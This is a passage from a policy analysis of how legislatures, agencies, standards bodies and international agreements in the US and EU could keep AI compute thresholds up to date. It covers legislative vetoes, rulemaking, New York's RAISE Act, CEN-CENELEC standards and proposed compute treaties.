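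About two weeks later, the Court applied the ruling to vetoes over agency rules, including a type that needed a vote in both houses. Congress had used that type in 1982 to cancel a Federal Trade Commission rule requiring used-car dealers to tell buyers about known defects, after the dealers lobbied hard against it. A legislative veto can therefore serve an industry's interests as well as protect the public from a regulator.

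The EU doesn't have this problem because its treaty expressly allows Parliament or the Council to object. If the US Commerce Department lowered an AI threshold to 10²⁵ and the Senate alone voted against the change, the vote would have no legal effect.

### What Congress can do instead

Congress passed a partial substitute, the Congressional Review Act, in 1996. An agency has to send each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office before the rule takes effect. A major rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, normally has to wait 60 days.

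Members of Congress then have a limited period to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 members can force a stalled resolution out of committee, and a simple majority can pass it. Debate can last no more than ten hours, which prevents a filibuster, the tactic a minority of senators can use to hold up most bills. But the resolution must also pass the House and go to the President. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect, and the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law that allows it.

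Agencies have submitted tens of thousands of rules to Congress since 1996. Congress overturned one in 2001, a total of 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and at least 16 in 2025. Nearly all of these reversals followed a change of party in the White House, when the new President was willing to cancel a predecessor's rules. Presidents have vetoed more than a dozen other resolutions to overturn rules, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes through 2025.

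This makes the procedure weak at stopping the government in power from redefining a metric to suit itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an official in the President's administration could raise the compute threshold. Congress could quickly pass a resolution against the increase, but the President would probably veto it. Congress could overturn the increase under the next President only if the agency had submitted it late enough in the previous President's term, because the special procedure expires for older rules.

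The ban on similar rules could also make a rejected metric hard to replace. After Congress overturned a rule on workplace ergonomics in 2001, the Labor Department never issued another general ergonomics standard. If Congress rejected an AI threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, an agency couldn't be sure whether a new threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ was "substantially the same". The European Commission, by contrast, can adopt a corrected act as soon as it has consulted its experts again.

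Unlike the EU's procedure, the American one can apply to guidance as well as formal regulations. In 2018 Congress overturned a 2013 bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on discrimination in car loans, after GAO had concluded that the bulletin was a rule. Congress could probably review a counting rule in the same way, even if the agency called it guidance. However, the Act doesn't cover the President's own decisions, so it wouldn't have applied to the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order.

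Congress can also require the executive to report a change and wait before making it, as it did for computer exports. The Court in *Chadha* did not object to such laws, because Congress still has to pass a law to stop the change. A stricter law would block any change until both houses approve it and the President signs. The House has passed bills that would require this for all major rules, but they haven't become law. For an AI threshold, requiring approval would bring back most of the delay of leaving every change to the legislature.

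### Blocking a change and forcing one

The EU's veto is better than these substitutes at stopping a convenient redefinition. If the Commission raised the threshold to help one company, a majority of Parliament could stop it within three months without anyone else's consent. The Commission knows this when it drafts a change, so the veto could influence the threshold even if Parliament never votes. The 2019 dispute over cars shows that the threat of a veto is credible, though the required majorities are high enough that the Commission will usually get its way.

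Parliament and the Council have to accept or reject a delegated act as a whole. Suppose the Commission adopts one that raises the compute threshold to 10²⁶ and adds a capability test for efficient models. Members who want the test but think 10²⁶ is too high can't remove the number. If they object, they lose both changes, perhaps for another year. The Commission could exploit this by combining a popular improvement with a change that suits itself. Members can ask for amendments during the consultation, but the Commission doesn't have to accept them.

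A veto also can't fix an outdated metric if the regulator never proposes a change. Parliament and the Council can object only to changes the Commission proposes, and the Commission has reasons to hesitate. A higher threshold would look like a favour to industry, and a lower one would anger governments that want fewer burdens on local firms.

The Swedish case suggests a partial remedy. The legislature could set the Commission a regular deadline, perhaps every six months, to either adopt a new threshold or publish its reasons for keeping the old one. A court could easily tell whether the Commission had missed the deadline, without deciding what the right number was. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, and the Commission could publish weak reasons, as two US administrations did in their reports on computer exports. But governments, companies and researchers would at least have an explanation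 to challenge, which they didn't have for the 10²⁵ threshold after France asked for a review.

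## Giving an agency the power to change the metric by rule

American agencies usually change thresholds like these by rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding regulations. An agency doesn't have to wait for Congress, but it has to publish its reasons, answer objections and, if somebody sues, defend the result in court. President Biden wanted the Commerce Department to keep the 10²⁶ threshold up to date in roughly this way. The department had published one proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

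### From a proposal to a court case

Suppose Congress had given the Commerce Department power over the threshold, and the department wanted to lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it would publish the proposed text with its evidence and invite comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It would then answer the significant comments and publish a final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule took effect. The White House's regulatory office also reviews important rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version.

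Anyone the rule harms can then sue. The court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and whether its explanation makes sense. It applies the same test when an agency loosens a rule. In 1981 the traffic safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had acted unlawfully, partly because it never explained why it hadn't required airbags instead. The Presidents' reports on computer exports had gaps at least as large, but Congress could respond only by passing a law.

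Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary widely. Researchers at the Cato Institute found a median of 401 days between an agency's first official notice of a planned rule and the final version, although 1.7% of the rules took more than ten years. The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency* describes a study by Yackee and Yackee that found a similar median of twelve months. But a 2009 GAO review of 16 major rules found an average of about four years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the average at 4.4 years for economically significant rules that began with an extra round of comments.

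A new compute threshold could be one of the faster rules to issue if the duties attached to it were light. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million, a hundredth of the amount at which a rule usually counts as major. A threshold that triggered compulsory audits would need much more economic analysis and would attract more lawsuits. Speed matters because, at recent rates, the largest training runs grow about five- or sixfold in 401 days and 256- to 625-fold in four years.

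### When an agency can skip the comments

An agency can act faster if it has "good cause" to find that advance notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, describes the two usual methods in its recommendation *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*.

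In direct final rulemaking, the agency publishes a final rule that takes effect on a stated date unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency normally withdraws the rule and starts again with a proposal. The method suits changes that are, in the words of an earlier ACUS draft (2024), "insignificant in nature and impact". Commerce could use it to correct a unit, such as FLOP per second where the rule should have FLOP, but not to move the threshold tenfold, because some developer would object.

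An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency collects comments afterwards. According to ACUS, the agency must then consider the comments and publish a final version, even if it changes nothing. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could help somebody build a biological weapon, an agency with power over the threshold could try to lower it this way. A Congressional Research Service review (2025) lists serious threats to public safety among the grounds that courts have considered for issuing rules this way. The agency could also argue that a year's notice would give developers a year to release such models before the duties began.

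Ordinary technological progress is a weaker excuse for skipping public comment, because an agency that has watched a threshold go out of date for two years can't easily claim that it has no time to take comments.

A federal appeals court has also stopped an agency from using an interim rule to help one company. In January 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let makers of heavy diesel engines pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded its pollution limit. Only Navistar needed this, because it had chosen a technology that didn't meet the limit. Its competitors sued, and within five months the court threw the rule out, finding that its only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". Raising a compute threshold to spare a favoured developer would be much the same.

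The outcome is sometimes less predictable. Courts disagreed about whether the Attorney General could legally use an interim rule to apply sex-offender registration to people convicted before the law existed, and even about how strictly to review the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued 77 major rules without a proposal and asked for comments after issuing them, but had never responded to the comments in about a third of those cases.

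### How Executive Order 14110 lost its update clause

Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a placeholder. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

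Commerce used the interim thresholds quickly, sending companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. It took more than ten months to propose regular reporting, publishing the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The department expected the proposal to cover between zero and 15 companies. It kept the threshold at 10²⁶ and invited comments on the figure until 11 October.

The proposal changed the definition of a large computing cluster. It raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which would have brought in others. Finally, it specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would have halved its total.

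Commerce said it would update the thresholds over time, and that this might limit how many more companies had to report. That suggests it was thinking about raising the threshold as training runs grew, rather than lowering it as methods improved. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal and before Commerce had issued a final rule, so we don't know how Commerce would have changed the threshold. Later that year, California and New York wrote the placeholder into laws that no agency could update.

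A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally needs a new rulemaking to repeal a rule. But a new administration can stop enforcing a rule before repealing it. In January 2025 Commerce issued an interim final rule restricting exports of the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Only a statutory duty would have required a new administration to keep a threshold in place, and that duty would still have needed someone to enforce it.

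Trump's own order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, uses a different metric. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

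A cyber test measures danger more directly than training compute does, and the director can change the threshold without a proposal or a vote. There is some reason to keep the test secret, since publishing it could help developers train for it or show attackers what to try. But outsiders can't tell whether the government's threshold is sensible or has changed.

The rest of the framework is also hidden. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public didn't know. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it leaves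 out models whose weights anyone can download. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

There may be good reasons to exempt open models, which are generally less capable than the best closed ones. In a rulemaking, officials would have had to give those reasons, and a developer of closed models could have disputed them.

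### What New York's agency can change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Under the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will exercise powers that the paper describes as broad.

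Those powers do not include changing the threshold. The Act's definitions, as amended, specify 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue (New York State Senate, 2026). From 2028 the office must report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, and it can recommend updates to the law. California's Department of Technology has the same advisory role.

The office does have three other relevant powers. It can make rules to implement the Act "as needed". It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their safety frameworks. And it can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

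The office can impose more requirements on covered developers, but it can't extend the Act to efficient models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An agency with only these powers may respond to an outdated threshold by adding requirements for the companies it already regulates.

The office could still affect who is covered through its power to implement the Act. Like California's law, the Act doesn't mention synthetic data in its definition. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 10²⁵ to generate private training text. If the office ruled that generating the text was part of training, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the Act would apply.

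A rule covering distilled models would be riskier for the office. The 2025 version of the Act expressly covered some models made by distilling a frontier model, and the legislature removed that provision in 2026. A rule that brought those models back would invite the objection that the office was overruling the legislature. New York's highest court accepted a similar objection in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a state council's smoking restrictions after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of their own.

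### How much choice a legislature can hand over

Congress can give a federal agency much more freedom than New York gave its office. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for groups such as rural households and schools. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate that telecommunications companies must pay into the fund. The challengers argued that Congress should at least have set a maximum.

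The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to follow and some limits on its power, but it doesn't need to supply a number. In 2001 the Court had unanimously upheld a law that told the EPA to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A law telling an agency to identify AI models that could contribute to a defined catastrophe would probably pass the same test.

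*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) is the bigger obstacle for a vague law. For 40 years, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means.

Courts must still respect choices that Congress clearly gave to the agency. If a law covered "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency defined them as models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a court could prefer another meaning. If the law told the agency to define the term by rule, the court would ask whether the definition stayed within Congress's limits and whether the agency had explained it properly. A clear grant of power also helps the agency under the "major questions" doctrine, where courts want plain evidence that Congress meant an agency to make decisions of great economic or political importance.

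The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's expert report, recommends naming a competent updater, giving it data and resources, and limiting the options it can choose from. It also wants predictable reviews and fixed procedures. In outline, a clause that followed this advice and the recent cases could provide that:

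1. The threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and returns to its previous level if a court strikes down a change.
2. The agency may define "frontier model" by rule, including the metric, threshold and counting rule.
3. The definition must identify models that could materially contribute to a catastrophe, as the law defines it, and avoid covering others where practical.
4. The agency must consider capability tests, gains in efficiency, the number of developers affected and whether they can tell in advance that the law will cover them.
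5. One rule can move the compute threshold by no more than a factor of ten, and a new metric must wait 180 days before it takes effect.
6. Every six months the agency must either propose a change or publish its reasons for making none, and it must finish any rulemaking within six months of the proposal.
7. An emergency rule can take effect immediately but expires after nine months unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure.
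8. Each proposal must list the known models it would add or remove and the agency's meetings with their developers.

The second item deals with *Loper Bright*, and the third gives the agency its intelligible principle. The tenfold limit probably isn't necessary after *Consumers' Research*, but three justices wanted a stricter test, and a limit has little downside. Without the rest of the fifth item, an agency could easily evade the limit by replacing compute with another metric and covering whatever it liked. The 180 days would at least give Congress time to respond.

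Finishing a rule typically takes about a year, so the six-month deadline is ambitious. It is realistic only if the agency collects data continuously, much as the standing body that Erben and colleagues prefer would, rather than starting over with each proposal.

### Whether agencies keep their numbers current

Congress has often told agencies to review rules on a schedule. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener surveyed the practice for the Administrative Conference in 2021. The usual intervals are far too long for AI: five years for air-quality standards, six for the energy efficiency of appliances and ten for many rules that affect small businesses. After the survey, the Conference advised agencies to review rules more often where technology changes quickly.

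The EPA has had difficulty meeting even five-year deadlines. The Clean Air Act required it to review its standards for six common pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The table lists the health standard reviews the agency had completed by the end of 2024.

| Pollutant | Reviews completed | Longest time between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
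| Particulate matter | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 16 years |
| Lead | 2008, 2016 | 30 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 17 years |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 14 years |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 25 years |

Only two of these 23 decisions came within five years of the previous one: ozone in 1997 and particulate matter in 2024, when the EPA reconsidered a decision from 2020. The 2020 ozone review was about three months late, but most were years late.

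Delay undermined the standard for lead the most. The EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1978 and kept it for 30 years. After a Missouri environmental group sued, a court ordered the agency to finish its review, and the EPA then cut the limit tenfold. A deadline that people can enforce in court works eventually, but an AI threshold would be useless long before 30 years had passed.

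Air quality standards are unusually slow to change because the EPA has to assess a huge body of medical research each time. The Commerce Department has moved faster with AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600.

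A year after the first rule, Commerce replaced connection speed, a metric that Nvidia had learned to avoid, with a measure of performance relative to chip size, to bring the A800 under the restrictions. Commerce could use interim final rules for both changes because export controls are exempt from the usual comment procedure. Even so, Nvidia had found the gap within a month, and Commerce took eleven months to close it.

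### Expertise, capture and political control

An agency's best advantage over a legislature may be its access to private information, which legislators see only if someone chooses to give it to them. For much of 2026, outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. An agency with the Commerce Department's survey powers could have required the company to report the figures. Its staff could also have compared the figures with confidential test results and noticed when a threshold was missing dangerous models.

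Rulemaking also makes it harder for an agency to rely on bad reasons. GAO found the errors in the President's case for raising the limit on computer exports to 190,000 MTOPS only after the new limit took effect. In an ordinary rulemaking, a competitor could have pointed them out beforehand, and a court could have cancelled the increase if the agency ignored them.

Capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a serious concern because so few developers are involved. They know the technology best, can afford to comment on everything and may hire the agency's staff. Publishing comments and records of meetings helps, and companies often object when an agency favors a rival, as Navistar's competitors did. But companies are unlikely to object when all the large developers want the same change.

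Judicial review also protects companies from a threshold that is too low better than it protects the public from one that is too high. A developer that must write safety reports because an agency lowered the threshold can easily show that the rule harms it. When an agency raises the threshold, the people at risk from an unregulated model may not be able to show an injury specific enough to sue. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring stronger evidence for changes that remove models from regulation than for changes that add them.

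Political direction is harder to prevent. In 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone standard because of the burden it would place on a weak economy, and the agency waited four more years to adopt one. An executive order of February 2025 extended White House review to the significant rules of most independent agencies. There is a fair argument that an elected President should influence a choice this important, but a published record still matters because it lets voters see when an agency's decision went against its evidence.

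Staffing may be the most practical difficulty, since an agency with three engineers can't review a metric every six months. New York partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to pay the office's operating costs in proportionate shares. This protects the office from a shortage of tax revenue but doesn't help it match AI companies' salaries. The office's parent department has useful experience from regulating the cybersecurity of banks and insurers since 2017, but measuring a frontier model's capabilities is a different job.

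The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more sceptical. It concludes that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and favours laws that make developers disclose what they are doing. Disclosure laws are easier to maintain because they don't prescribe particular safeguards, but they still have to define which developers must disclose. California's and New York's laws both do so with the 10²⁶ threshold that Biden had expected Commerce to update.

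## Relying on standards bodies and expert panels

Laws on toys, lifts and electrical wiring usually leave technical details to standards that engineers write in private organisations. Legislators could define an AI metric in the same way and let specialists maintain it. The EU has tried a similar approach for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards were late, which was one reason legislators postponed the rules.

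### Citing a dated edition or the current one

Lawmakers and regulators can give another body's standard legal force by citing it in a law or rule, a practice called incorporation by reference. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and requires developers to count the operations as a standards body prescribes. The standard's 2027 edition leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, and its 2029 edition includes it. If the law cites the 2027 edition, the old counting rule still applies in 2029 and slowly goes out of date. If the law cites "the current edition", the new rule binds developers as soon as the standards body publishes it, and some models cross the threshold without a decision by any public official.

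US federal agencies can cite only a dated edition of a standard in their regulations. The Office of the Federal Register has to approve each citation, and its approval doesn't extend to later editions, so an agency that wants to cite a newer one has to amend its rule. The federal workplace safety rule on overhead cranes cited a 1967 design standard for more than fifty years, although engineers had revised the standard many times.

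A 1996 Pennsylvania law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairment using the latest edition of a guide from the American Medical Association. A rating below 50% could move a worker to benefits that ran out after 500 weeks. The Association published two new editions after the law passed. In 2017 the state's highest court struck the provision down because legislators had let a private body rewrite the formula without setting any limits. The legislature responded in 2018 by lowering the threshold to 35% and naming one edition of the guide. This solved the legal problem, but later editions won't apply unless the legislature amends the law.

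Federal courts are more willing to allow private advice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers also objected to a private company estimating how much money the telephone subsidy fund needed. The Supreme Court accepted the arrangement because the company answered to the Federal Communications Commission, which made the final decision. An agency could ask an engineering body to propose a new AI threshold every six months, as long as the agency made the final decision.

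EU law has a similar limit. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution couldn't hand broad policy choices to private bodies. A law that automatically adopted whatever threshold a standards body published next would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

Two later judgments brought European standards closer to ordinary law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin youth centre damaged by a swelling mineral in the stone under its floors. The Court ruled that a European standard for such stone was part of EU law, partly because the European Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies normally sell these documents, but the Court held that the public interest required the Commission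 to disclose them. If a standard determined which AI models triggered legal duties, developers could therefore ask judges to interpret it and the public could demand to read it.

### From the Commission's request to legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards. CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The request covers high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines mainly by their use, so accuracy is the subject closest to a capability metric.

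Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21. The public can comment on each draft through the national bodies, which then normally hold a final vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were following the work in February 2026 but couldn't vote and took no part in the drafting.

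The Commission has more control once a standard is finished, when it checks whether the standard meets the Act's requirements, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. It has ruled out relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because that standard treats risk differently from the Act.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. The reference is to a dated edition, so a revised standard needs a new assessment.

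A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a published standard, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. This gives legislators much less control than their veto over delegated acts.

### Why the high-risk rules had to wait

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, 69 days later, which the standards bodies also missed.

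In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already working in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The new target was the end of 2026.

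CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of compliance, because the Commission still has to publish a reference to the standard. The standard on risk management was further behind, and Germany's public consultation on the draft ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

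By then the European Parliament and Council had postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The new law gives the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and producing other guidance.

The quality management standard took 38 months from the first request. At recent rates, the largest training runs would have grown roughly 80- to 160-fold in that time. A standard for counting FLOP would be much shorter than one for managing risk, so a committee might finish it sooner. But European standards take six years on average, and a Commission proposal from October 2026 aims to cut this only to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

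The economist Timothy Simcoe found that the committees that write internet standards took longer to agree as the internet became more commercial and companies had more at stake. There is no good evidence that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately delayed the work, but companies gained 16 months without the main high-risk duties, so those with experts on the committee had little commercial reason to hurry.

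A legislature can avoid this problem by keeping the old metric in force until a new one is ready, or by letting a public authority write a substitute. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use that power and was considering guidance instead.

### Bodies that advise or measure

The EU's scientific panel is more directly connected to the 10²⁵ threshold. The AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and helps it develop tests. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a specific risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the heavier duties.

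DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 3% below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on pre-training alone, would be an obvious candidate for an alert. If panel members suspected that post-training had taken it over the threshold, or that it matched the most advanced models anyway, they could send an alert with their reasons. The Commission could then demand information from DeepSeek, test the model and designate it, or it could do nothing. The panel can't designate the model itself or change the threshold.

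Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, coordinated a pool of outside experts who produced six studies on matters such as compute thresholds, modified models and the number of people a model reaches. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission did not have to follow them. It has not adopted the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended in one of the six.

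In the United States, the main body that measures AI capabilities is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models for risks such as hacking, usually under voluntary agreements with developers, and helps write voluntary standards. It can choose its own tests but cannot decide which models a law covers. The federal bills discussed earlier would give it or a successor a statutory role.

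For now, CAISI depends heavily on the administration. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and changed its mission without a new law. That September it published tests in which DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones on performance, cost and security. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The tests may still have been sound, but a law that relied on CAISI's scores would need some protection against a government that preferred particular results.

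| Body | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 | The content of a draft standard | Whether following the standard creates a presumption of compliance |
| EU scientific panel | Whether to send a qualified alert | Whether to designate a model or change the threshold |
| Joint Research Centre's pool of experts | The findings of their studies | Whether the Commission acts on them |
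| CAISI | Its own tests and voluntary guidance | Which models a law covers |

### Who writes the standards and who pays

Nobody outside JTC 21 can say with confidence whom its members represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members for a January 2025 report and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission cites a later survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Both figures could be right if some consultants with corporate clients called themselves independent.

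The experts' affiliations are hard to check, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Participants who use what they heard in meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) said that data protection and copyright prevented broad publication of the membership list and minutes. It added that anyone interested could ask to take part through a national body.

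Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked that the committee follow the same rules as the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument for letting developers help write a cybersecurity test, but a much weaker one for letting them help set a threshold that decides which of them have legal duties. Either way, it doesn't justify keeping the names of committee members' employers secret.

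The Commission also argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment doesn't cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, published with its *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had left that question open. The Ombudsman ended the inquiry on 25 November, finding no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

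Companies usually pay for their own experts' time. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year in grants to four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, to cover their work on standards in every subject. The trade unions' share is €366,000. The grants do give these organisations some influence, as the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on widening participation. But four organisations can't follow every draft as closely as a large company can follow the few that affect its products.

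National standards bodies also sell the standards that the committees write. DIN, the German body, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management. The Commission's October proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, which would help small developers but require the standards bodies to find other income.

Cigarettes show how much an industry can gain from a favourable measurement method. EU law limits the tar from a cigarette to 10 milligrams, measured by a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The method leaves open the filter's tiny ventilation holes, which smokers often cover with their fingers or lips. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute tested about 100 brands with the holes blocked and with bigger, more frequent puffs, and its tar readings were 2 to 26 times higher than those from the ISO method.

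A 2001 study of internal tobacco industry documents by Stella Bialous and Derek Yach found that the industry's joint research organisation had played a major part in developing ISO's tobacco standards. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the EU's use of ISO's measurement methods, ruling that the industry's participation didn't by itself make the law invalid. The legal limit for tar was still 10 milligrams per cigarette, but it restricted cigarettes much less than it appeared to. A FLOP threshold would be vulnerable in the same way if a few developers wrote the rule for counting FLOPs.

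### Compute limits in international agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international treaty under which a technical body would follow trends in AI and adjust limits on compute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could reach in a week or two. It would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Training V4-Pro took nearly ten times the compute the treaty would allow, so the technical body's decisions about the training limit would determine which models countries may build.

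*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise a global compute limit. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. For example, if developers had needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score and one of them then reached it with 5 × 10²⁴, the panel might halve the limit. The paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. It leaves open which tests to use, so whoever chose them would have a lot of influence over the limit.

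An expert panel can't make a powerful country accept its answer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss an agreement that would require AI chips above a performance threshold to carry a tamper-resistant device for checking how people use them. They expect member states to renegotiate that threshold continuously and to need some form of consensus. Without consensus, a country that makes its own chips could ignore a new threshold and produce chips without the device.

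When a body decides by consensus, any member can block a change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced its MTOPS measure of computer performance in 2005, decides this way, and Russia is a member. In 2024 the United States and several allies went outside the arrangement to introduce matching export controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment.

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer offers a better model. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Technical panels review the evidence at least every four years, but governments decide whether to change the limits. The original 1987 agreement would only have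 halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992, members had agreed that developed countries would stop producing them almost entirely by 1996.

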